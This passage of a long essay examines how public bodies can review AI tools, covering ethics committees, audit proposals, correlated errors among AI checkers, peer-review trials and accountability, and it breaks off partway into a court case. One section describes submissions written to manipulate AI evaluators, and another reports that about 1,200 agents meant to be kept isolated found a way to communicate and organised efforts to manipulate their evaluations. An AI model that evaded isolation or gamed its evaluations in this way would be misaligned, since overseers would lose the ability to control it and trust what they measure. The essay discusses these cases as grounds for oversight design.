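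The committee also had no rule for when a tool already in use should be reviewed again. It received updates when someone asked for them or the lab offered them. Kayser-Bril reports in *An English police force created its own ethics committee* that critics doubt the committee is a strong enough check on the police.

### What the body examines and who sits on it

A small body can't read thousands of files, so it will mostly examine systems rather than individual outputs. It also has to know how officials will use an output before it can set the output's weight.

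Some police interviewees in the West Midlands thought that the ethics committee's questions about deployment intruded on the chief constable's independence. In July 2021 the committee replied, in effect, that it could hardly judge a model without knowing how the force would use it. *EC Minutes and Advice* (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2022) records that in March 2022 members asked how strongly the police would rely on an analysis of knife crime and what interventions would follow. These are the right questions for setting weight, although none of the committee's standard recommendations specifies how much weight an analysis should receive. Oswald and colleagues suggest that senior operational officers regularly attend committee meetings to explain the planned use.

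The choice of members affects which problems the body notices. In the committee's early meetings, the lab tried to explain its statistics to members without the background to follow them, and mostly failed. The committee then recruited more statisticians and data scientists, and one member said they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. Relying on a few specialists saves time, but nobody else is likely to catch their mistakes.

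People affected by a tool may notice what specialists don't. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to make healthcare decisions. Patients realised that its results were wrong while officials and its designers insisted that it was working as intended. He suggests that a standing committee of community members could build up expertise. Agencies might need to pay members, since the work could be too much for volunteers, but would have to avoid giving them a reason to please the agency.

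Specialists and elected or affected members are useful for different questions. Specialists should measure how often a benefits tool wrongly refuses a claim. Elected or affected people have more right to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in return for faster payments, because that is a value judgement.

An agency that appoints and funds its own reviewers gets people who know its work and can see its data quickly, but it also controls their jobs. According to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *annual report 2022 to 2024*, the UK Home Office sponsors the group and commissions it to examine the department's own use of AI. Members may still give frank advice, but the department could commission less of it if it dislikes what they say. A legislature could make a body more independent by appointing members for fixed terms and setting its budget several years ahead. Charging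 suppliers a fee would save public money, but the body would lose income whenever its strictness put suppliers off.

### Green's two stages

Green's survey found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. He proposes that an agency first write a report justifying any algorithm it wants to use for high-stakes decisions, along with any human oversight of it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

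The report has to establish that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm is, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. Decisions with higher stakes require stronger proof that the algorithm is trustworthy.

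| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green would start with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results suggested that decisions would improve. It would then keep monitoring how the tool is used, for instance by checking whether officials override it more often for one racial group than another.

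An agency can avoid an expensive mistake by testing a system with the staff who will use it. Karanicolas describes how the US patent office piloted a system called Sigma but never deployed it, because it made work more efficient only for users with a computer science background.

For the second stage, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could instead use the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it dealt with them.

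The proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency. If a tool fails, the agency's leaders also can't easily blame a caseworker for missing errors that no experiment showed caseworkers could catch. But the transparency test would exclude many commercial language models, because their developers keep the training data secret. An agency might therefore have to reject a closed model that makes few errors and keep a slower process that makes more. Councillors can vote on whether a tool is worth its risks, but they need someone to tell them whether the agency's experiments were sound.

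### Caputo's dossier, change trigger and audits

Caputo relies more on experts and courts. He would extend the record of an American agency's decision to include a Model and System Dossier for any new AI system the agency will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier could have nine elements, and its length would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts incoming mail.

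| Element | What the agency documents |
|---|---|
| System identity, scope and decision role | What the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether reviewers actually use their discretion |
| Data provenance | The training and operating data, with known gaps |
| Performance evaluation | Error rates and other measures, including results for different groups |
| Stress testing and red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and what the agency did about the failures |
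| Monitoring plan | How the agency will notice declining performance, and what result triggers a review |
| Explainability and traceability | What anyone can reconstruct about how the system reached an output, and the limits of those explanations |
| Change log | Retraining, new data and other changes, with reasons |
| Governance and accountability | Who owns the system, authorises changes and deals with problems |
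| Procurement and vendor constraints | Rights to audit the system and see its data, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

Agencies already record some of this information, but people affected by a federal AI tool have no right to enforce the White House memorandum. Under Caputo's proposal, a person challenging a decision could argue in court that the dossier was deficient, for instance because the agency had ignored a known flaw.

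Caputo's second idea is a material-model-change trigger, which separates important updates from routine ones. The test is whether an update changes outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effects on different groups, or the basic structure of the system. After a material change, the agency would update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. If the update changed the standard that the agency applies in practice, Caputo thinks the agency would have amended its rule and should follow the usual procedure for amendments.

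The agency would set thresholds for changes in outcomes beforehand, but a threshold based on the refusal rate could miss changes in individual decisions. If an old and a new version each refuse 200 of the same 1,000 claims, but only 160 of those refusals are the same, 80 people would get a different answer even though the refusal rate hasn't changed. To detect changes in reasoning, Caputo suggests comparing activity inside the neural network on fixed test cases. An agency that rents a closed commercial model usually can't see that activity, but it can compare the outputs.

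Under his third idea, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical parts of an AI-assisted decision were reasonable if the agency had complied with a defined audit regime. To comply, the agency would have to produce the dossier, test and monitor the system, and get independent confirmation that the system met the standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

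Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each AI output, because an agency could invent a plausible explanation afterwards without checking whether the system works. Judges can assess whether an agency followed a required procedure, even though they can't assess a neural network.

Three layers of auditors would do the technical work:

- Audit units inside agencies would know the systems best, but might share the blind spots of the teams they check.
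- Outside government auditors would provide a more independent view. They would include the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and inspectors general, who investigate individual agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal technical body, could help set standards.
- A central office would concentrate on systems that affect many people or involve high-stakes areas such as policing, immigration and benefits.

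Deference to an audit determines how a court treats the agency's technical work, not how much an official should rely on a tool's output. An audit could correctly find, by proper methods, that a tool is mediocre. A court might then accept the audit while a review body told officials to treat the tool's output as background reading. Deference would be dangerous if judges took a completed audit as proof of a good result, so the audit standards would need to set pass marks for particular uses as well as list the tests.

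Green's approach suits the first decision to adopt a tool, since the public can still refuse the tool before the agency has spent years relying on it. But a council can't vote on every software update. Caputo's trigger handles updates better, and the two proposals could be combined.

### Better decisions or better justifications

*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) responds to an essay in which Caputo argued that AI could improve how bureaucracies think and decide. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, objects that more capable agencies won't make better decisions if their officials' incentives stay the same. An official who has settled on a policy for political or career reasons could use AI to write a more convincing case for it without improving the decision.

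He also argues that AI can weaken the information that agencies receive. Writing a substantive comment on a proposed regulation used to take expertise and money, so a detailed comment suggested that its author had something at stake. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, agencies may discount all such comments, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fabricated, New York's attorney general found. The same problem affects Green's second stage wherever approval relies on public comments.

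Replying in a note above Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) might help create those incentives. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly, which would make it harder for agencies to get away with weak justifications.

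This answers only part of the objection, because someone also has to act on what the examination finds. Caputo acknowledges that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to. In the Robodebt case, tribunal members found the flaw, but the department continued the scheme.

Broughel's objection also applies to some kinds of evidence more than others. An agency can write a polished account of its monitoring plan whether or not it intends to follow it. It has much less control over an error rate if the review body picks the cases and independent assessors determine the correct answers. A review body worried about the objection should therefore give such measurements more weight than explanations, and later check whether the approved tool performed as the agency predicted.

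### Rulings, publication and appeals

If a review body only gives advice, the decision stays with the official who is legally responsible for it. Staff may also be more open with reviewers who can't stop their project. The argument for binding rulings is that an agency under pressure to save money can ignore advice. The West Midlands records don't show how often this happens.

A ruling could instead have presumptive weight, meaning that an agency could depart from it only after publishing its reasons. This seems a sensible default, with binding refusals for tools that could wrongly deprive people of their liberty or basic income. A binding limit on weight is also legally safer than an order to follow a tool, since a statute might not let anyone hand an official's decision to a machine.

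Conditions must be precise enough to check. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020), members objected to a statement that there were "no plans" to share a modern slavery model's output with immigration authorities. Plans can change, and the members wanted an outright commitment not to share it.

The body should publish its reasons as well as its conclusions. The West Midlands committee deliberates in private, and the lab relies on the minutes to learn what worried members. One interviewee recalled preparing to address one concern, then finding that the committee had meant another. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's office publishes agendas, briefing notes, evaluations and minutes, which is more than many public bodies do. Oswald and colleagues also recommend publishing how the advice affected each project, and keeping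 a bank of past reviews so that members don't have to solve the same problem twice.

Some material should stay private, because a supplier that knows the test cases can tune its product to them, and fraudsters could exploit a full description of a fraud model. Karanicolas would let agencies withhold information about enforcement only if disclosure would clearly harm the administration of justice and the harm outweighed the public interest.

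Agencies and claimants both need a way to appeal, since an agency may think that the body misread its evidence, and claimants may think that the body approved a harmful tool. If only the agency could appeal, the body's members would learn that only refusals cause them trouble. A new panel of specialists could hear disputes about measurement, while a court decides whether the body acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. A refusal should normally stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise an agency could keep using a rejected tool until the case ended.

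### A worked example

In this fictional example, a benefits agency wants to use an AI tool that recommends paying or refusing claims. The review body draws a random sample of 1,000 past claims, and independent assessors work out the right answer to each. The tool is wrong in 40 cases, or 4%.

The sample includes 100 claims from people with irregular earnings, such as casual workers. The tool is wrong in 12 of these (12%) and in 28 of the other 900 (about 3%). If it were equally accurate for both groups, at least 12 of the 40 errors would fall among the irregular earners by chance in fewer than one in 2,000 audits. The exact error rate for irregular earners is less certain, because 12 errors in 100 claims are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

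The body also needs to know how well officials do without the tool. Suppose they decide the same claims and get 8% wrong in each group. The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims, a month's work for the agency.

| How the agency decides | Errors among 1,000 irregular earners | Errors among 9,000 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Tool followed in every case | 120 | 280 | 400 |
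| Tool followed for others only, with officials no better or worse for seeing it | 80 | 280 | 360 |

Following the tool everywhere would halve the total number of errors, but irregular earners would suffer 50% more of them than before. The body could therefore make three rulings:

1. For most claimants, the output has presumptive weight, so only departures from it need a reason.
2. For irregular earners, the output is one input among several. The official records a view before seeing it, then weighs it with the other evidence and gives reasons whichever way the decision goes.
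3. Each quarter, assessors check a random sample of 400 claims from the larger group. If they find 20 or more errors, the body reviews the tool again.

The agency has the burden of proof, and the audit gives no reason to presume that the tool is right about irregular earners. That is enough to support the second ruling, even without proof that officials do better for these claimants. The difference between 12 errors and 8 in 100 claims could easily be chance.

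If the error rate for the larger group stays at about 3%, the third ruling would cause a false alarm roughly once every nine years. If the rate doubled, the first quarterly sample would have about an 87% chance of triggering a review. A lower threshold would catch smaller increases in the error rate but cause more false alarms.

The supplier should also have a way to earn more weight for its tool's analysis. If the supplier improves the tool, the body could test the improved version on 300 new claims from irregular earners and grant it presumptive weight if it makes no more than 15 errors. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time would have about a 97% chance of passing, compared with about 3% for a tool that is wrong 8% of the time, as the officials are.

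Events such as a new model version or a change in benefit law should also trigger a review. Karanicolas suggests that an agency could reopen its risk assessment once successful appeals pass a threshold. This trigger could expose a fault that affects only 30 people, who might never appear in a random sample.

Officials can tell from a claim whether someone's earnings are irregular. The solution would be harder to apply if the tool did badly for an ethnic group, because officials would have to treat claimants differently by ethnicity, which equality law might forbid. The body might then have to give the tool less weight for everyone or refuse it until the supplier fixed the problem.

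### Capture, delay, rubber-stamping and expertise

An agency or supplier can capture a review body, so that its members come to serve the interests they are supposed to check. Public meetings don't prevent this. Karanicolas warns that a mere chance to give feedback can be a "procedural smokescreen" for capture or for decisions that officials have already made. Fixed terms, an independent budget and the right of members to publish a dissent help. It also matters who chooses the auditors, because an agency that can pick its own will be tempted to pick a lenient one. But people who understand complex systems well have often worked for the companies that build them, and a body that excluded them all might not understand what it was approving.

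Delaying a useful tool allows avoidable errors to continue, which critics of AI sometimes overlook. In the benefits example, the three rulings would prevent about 440 errors a month compared with officials working alone, so a six-month review would leave about 2,640 avoidable errors. If the tool were worse than the officials, the same delay would prevent harm, but nobody knows which is true until someone has tested it. The body can shorten the wait by testing a tool on live claims without showing officials the outputs. A deadline would also help, as long as the tool isn't approved automatically when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would reward the agency for submitting its evidence late.

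Caputo considers the related objection that his system would add another layer of procedure. He mainly answers that an audit can cover thousands of decisions, so oversight should grow more slowly than the work it checks. He accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the models. The quarterly checks in the example would take about 270 hours at 40 minutes per claim. That is little work for an agency with 30,000 claims a quarter, but not for a small town with 500.

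A body can also become a rubber stamp. As with an official's override rate, its approval rate alone can't show whether this has happened, because agencies may have learned to submit only good tools. Police staff in the West Midlands began to anticipate the committee's questions before presenting a project. Comparing the error rates the body expected with those officials later found would be a better test. An auditor could also adapt the idea of seeded errors by planting a serious flaw in a practice submission and checking whether the body finds it.

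Approvals of AI tools should expire after a set period, say two years. Karanicolas argues that agencies need to be willing to retire tools that don't deliver results, and an expiry date means somebody has to justify the tool again. Otherwise the agency may keep using it only because nobody wants to admit that the money was wasted.

Lack of expertise is the hardest of the four problems to solve with rules. The West Midlands committee had technical members, but the minutes contain no comment on the fall in its reoffending model's precision. Clearer reporting might have helped, because members are more likely to discuss "62 of every 100 people flagged did not belong in this class" than "precision 0.38" in a table.

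Few local authorities could afford their own specialists, and Caputo thinks even federal auditors would need more technical capacity. A national laboratory could test each tool once and share the results, and local bodies would then decide how much weight to give the tool's analysis. They would still have to check a sample of their own cases, because a tool that works well in a city with many salaried employees may do badly in a farming district where most earnings are seasonal.

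## Can AI systems be used to check AI analysis?

Even a review body that has tested a tool thoroughly may face thousands of AI summaries and drafts that nobody has time to read. Long records were a problem before AI. Caputo gives the example of a US air quality rule that changed a single number, the limit on fine particles. The agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. At two minutes per comment, one person would need about 13 working years to read them.

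AI makes the backlog worse if the people submitting work may use it but the people checking that work may not. According to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), research policy increasingly allows grant applicants to use generative AI but forbids reviewers from using it, which risks worse reviews or longer waits. An obvious response is to let the people checking the work use AI too.

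### Is checking cheaper than producing?

Caputo argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public examine long records at much lower cost. A residents' group that can't afford an expert could ask an AI system which studies support an agency's estimate of deaths prevented, what assumptions it relies on, and whether page 40 contradicts page 900. Checking an analysis can be much quicker than producing it. A team may need months to build a model of air pollution, but a reader who knows where to look can confirm in a minute that a figure in the report matches its source.

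Whether an AI checker saves time overall depends partly on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a record has 10,000 pages and a person needs two minutes to check each one, or about 333 hours. An AI checker flags 200 passages, and a person needs 20 minutes to examine each. That takes about 67 hours, which is a large saving if the flagged passages include most of the serious errors. If the checker flags more than 1,000 passages, reading the whole record is quicker.

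Omissions are harder to check than quotations. A checker can confirm a quotation with one page, but to show that an agency ignored an important study, it needs information about which studies exist.

Researchers could test the argument by giving two groups of reviewers the same records, containing errors AI systems made in real use, and giving only one group an AI checker. If the checker did not increase the number of serious errors found per hour, the argument would be false for records of that kind. The argument would also fail in practice if agencies used AI to write much longer records, because the total work of checking could increase even as the work per page fell.

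### Different models make the same mistakes

A checker is useful only if it gets right what the first system got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

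Models' errors can overlap more on specialised questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not be used to identify which one. Errors in forecasts also overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

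Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all appear to fail wherever the key is wrong.

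AI judges can also favour answers like their own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this overrated the less accurate ones, especially those from the same company as the judge. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A public body should therefore avoid checking a supplier's model with another from the same supplier, though using a judge from a different supplier only partly solves the problem.

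### What a second AI opinion is worth

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. AI checkers that are also wrong 10% of the time then decide the same cases. The table shows the results if all the systems' errors are independent and if they have a correlation of 0.56 between every pair of systems. The correlation comes from assuming that in 56% of cases something in the file leads all the systems to the same answer, right or wrong, and that they err independently in the rest.

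| Outcome | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that pass one checker | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations that pass a majority vote of three checkers | 3 | 57 |
| Right recommendations that one checker rejects | 90 | 40 |
| Right recommendations that a majority of three rejects | 25 | 11 |

When errors are correlated, one checker misses 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and adding two more checkers catches only three of those 60. The larger panel mostly reduces false alarms.

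Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of votes. If $n$ checkers have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three checkers with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4, and no number of extra checkers could raise this above $1/0.56$, or about 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven developers were worth about 2.2 independent votes on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

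Disagreement between AI systems is more useful than agreement for finding errors. In the correlated example, one checker disagrees with the tool in 80 cases, and the tool is wrong in 40 of them. A random sample of 80 cases would contain only about eight errors. Officials with time to examine 80 files should therefore start with the disagreements. They also need to sample the other 920 cases, because those contain the 60 errors that both systems made.

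A public body could look for checkers that make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first dataset, though, the three leading models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. Giving the checker different information may work better. A checker that looks up an applicant's address in a population register can catch a misread form even if it uses the same language model as the first tool.

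### Trials in scientific peer review

Large conferences provide some of the best controlled evidence on AI in reviewing, because they handle thousands of papers and can assign conditions at random. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations that randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper might already answer, and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new criticisms.

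Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which versions had been revised found the revised ones clearer and more informative. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review. These results show that AI can help people express their criticisms, but not that the reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of banning reviewers from using language models. For 16,877 papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the authors agreed that reviewers could use language models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a complete ban. With the ban, the average score was 3.31 and the conference accepted 27.0%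 of the papers. Without it, the average score was 3.32 and the conference accepted 26.5%. Reviews were about 7% longer without the ban.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported a use it prohibited. The trial therefore measures the effect of a policy that many people broke, and provides little evidence about what would happen if AI judged the papers. Decisions on individual papers could also have differed even though acceptance rates were similar.

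Human reviewers often miss planted errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws.

Two studies without random assignment suggest that AI can write useful peer reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a conference pilot that generated all its AI reviews in less than a day. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred these to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as highly as the best human review for 48.6% of the papers. The model raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer, but its points were less often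 correct. A public body could use such a system to list possible problems, provided someone checked the list.

### Scoring grant applications

Grant decisions are closer to other public decisions because an official body chooses who gets money. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils, then compared those scores with the ones people had already given. The comparison was retrospective, so the models did not affect any award.

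The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. For members of the final panels, the correlation with the model was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Given two applications, the model would have picked the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time. The models were fairly small and saw only two sections of each application, so stronger models with the full text might do better.

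The la Caixa foundation in Spain already uses a language model to help screen grant proposals. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), two experts quickly review the proposals with the lowest AI scores, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. The experts can therefore keep a good proposal that the model scored too low, while a weak proposal that scored too high goes on to a full review. The experts' check is less independent if they know that the model gave a low score.

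These results apply best to public tasks in which AI helps someone improve a draft or decides which files people read first. They are weaker evidence for letting AI refuse an asylum claim or a benefit, because a refused applicant may have nowhere else to apply, whereas a scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal. The AI in these studies also mostly commented on work that people had written. A checker that finds flaws in human work may miss more of them in an AI draft, because the checker and the AI that wrote the draft may make the same mistakes.

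### Text written for an AI reader

People who know that AI will read their submission may write for the AI instead of the official. Thelwall and colleagues warn that grant applicants may do this, and Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people or AI systems could use papers and reviews to manipulate AI evaluators. Such manipulation is possible because language models can respond to content that a human reader wouldn't notice. The ICML organisers used this weakness to catch some of the reviewers who broke the ban.

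A misleading application might fool one official but not the next, whereas a trick that fools a widely used model could work in every application that model reads. Adding similar models to a panel may not help, because the same trick could fool them too. People should therefore read some of the applications that AI rates highly, as well as those it rejects.

Broughel points out that detailed comments on public consultations now take almost no effort to write. *DOCKET* (2026) is a dataset of 42.3 million comments on US regulations. Its commenters address specific provisions and bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases. These findings don't support the common belief that low-quality comments swamp agencies, and they are a reason not to dismiss mass participation. But past comments can't show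 how AI writing will change future ones.

The researchers also asked language models how proposed rules should change. The models mostly repeated claims made by government and industry commenters, and rarely those made by unions, advocacy groups or individuals. Asking a model to write as a particular kind of person did not fix this. If many people use the same models to write comments, the concerns those models leave out could become rarer in the record, and an AI summary might then omit the few that remain.

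An agency can reduce both problems by giving little weight to how many comments make the same point. AI could group near-identical comments, leaving staff more time to read the unusual ones. One comment from a nurse about how a rule affects night shifts might deserve more attention than 5,000 versions of the same paragraph.

### Does a persuasive explanation help the reviewer?

A convincing explanation from an AI checker may not be a reliable sign that its verdict is correct, because AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. On British policy questions, AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the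 topics and prepared in advance. Another experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

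The participants were members of the public talking to systems instructed to persuade them. An official with the file and time to check it is in a better position. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but this doesn't help if the official signs the decision the same day.

Suppose a tool gives 30 reasons for refusing a benefit, three of which are false, and the official has time to check three reasons chosen at random. The chance that all three checked reasons are true is about 72%, and finding them true could make the official more confident in a flawed recommendation. If the tool had to give only its three most important reasons, each with a link to the evidence, the official could check them all. A length limit would stop the tool from overwhelming the reviewer with claims, though it would not prevent omissions. Explanations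 are most helpful when they show reviewers where to look, as the linked quotations did in the Los Angeles court trial.

### Giving authority to AI agents

Törnberg proposes principles for institutions made up of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. His main example is a scientific journal in which agents write, review and edit papers. An agent would gain editorial authority by performing well and would have to record its decisions and reasons. Independent appeals could overturn those decisions. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. An identifiable person or organisation would be accountable for each agent.

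He would also separate whether a claim is sound from how much attention it deserves. People would set the institution's goals and decide which risks are acceptable. This suits public decisions because it keeps value choices away from the agents that check facts.

The proposals are untested. Törnberg acknowledges that principles from human institutions may not work for AI agents, and suggests experiments that give similar groups of agents different rules. He runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal that uses some of the principles, but this doesn't show that they improve decisions. He also describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. So a rule that AI reviewers must judge separately needs technical barriers to enforce it.

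Basing authority on performance can also reward luck. Suppose 20 checkers are each right 90% of the time and an agency tests them on 50 cases. If their errors are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will get 48 or more right. The agency might promote that checker because it seems 96% accurate, even though it is no better than the others. Testing the winner again on new cases would correct this. Törnberg also warns that performance measures may encourage agents to conform and that promotion based on past results may concentrate power among established evaluators.

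An appeal to another AI system may not be an independent check either. With an error correlation of 0.56, the second system in the earlier example would repeat 60 of the first system's 100 mistakes. When the stakes are high, a person should therefore hear the appeal and look at the original evidence before reading either system's explanation.

### Which checks to give to AI

The evidence supports using AI for checks that people can verify cheaply, and for deciding what people should examine first.

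| Task | Role for an AI checker | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations, dates and figures to a file | Check every output | Sample the cases it passes |
| Improving an official's draft | Point out vague reasons and overlooked passages | Decide which suggestions to accept |
| Finding flaws in a long analysis | List possible problems | Confirm each one and look for omissions |
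| Choosing which files to examine | Flag disagreements between systems | Examine the flagged files and a random sample of the rest |
| Approving an analysis because several models agree | None | Test the analysis against independent evidence |
| Refusing a claim or choosing between close applications | Advice at most | Make the decision |
| Deciding how to balance competing interests | Set out the options | Choose between them |

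Before relying on an AI checker, a public body should measure how many wrong outputs it catches and how many right ones it rejects, as it would for a human reviewer. The test should use real mistakes made by the system being checked. A checker may catch 90% of the errors that staff invent and still miss most of the real ones, because real errors are more likely to be ones the checker would also make.

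## Who answers for a decision that relied on AI, and how can it be challenged?

If an AI system, its checkers and the official all miss the same mistake, the person it harms needs someone to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

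A public body that publishes a description of its algorithm doesn't meet this definition unless somebody can question the body and act on its answers. An AI system can't be the actor. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but it can't pay compensation or be dismissed, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its output.

### Many hands

Suppose a council's AI tool misreads a form and cuts a disabled woman's care by ten hours a week. Four parties could each truthfully defend their part in the error. The vendor says the council scanned forms that the tool was never built to read. The analyst who set up the tool followed a manager's instructions. The caseworker who signed the letter had five minutes for the file and couldn't see how the tool reached its result. The council's chief executive approved a budget and never saw the formula.

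Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or only its head, or every member for everything, or each person for their own contribution. The woman is best off if the council answers as an organisation, because she can then complain without first finding out who made the mistake. But a council that pays compensation out of public money may not change anything, so the people who chose, tested and approved the tool should also answer within the council for their own part. The vendor usually answers to the council under their contract, but the woman may have no claim under it because she didn't sign it.

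### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

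One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

A caseworker who approves AI recommendations can end up in the same position, which Green warned could happen under rules on human oversight. Before blaming the caseworker, a forum should ask whether they had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. If they lacked any of these, most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the job. But a caseworker who had all three can't reasonably blame the tool.

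### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided by a federal court in New York on 7 May 2026, is the most important American ruling so far on who answers for an AI output. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research, books, archives and museum programmes. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued.

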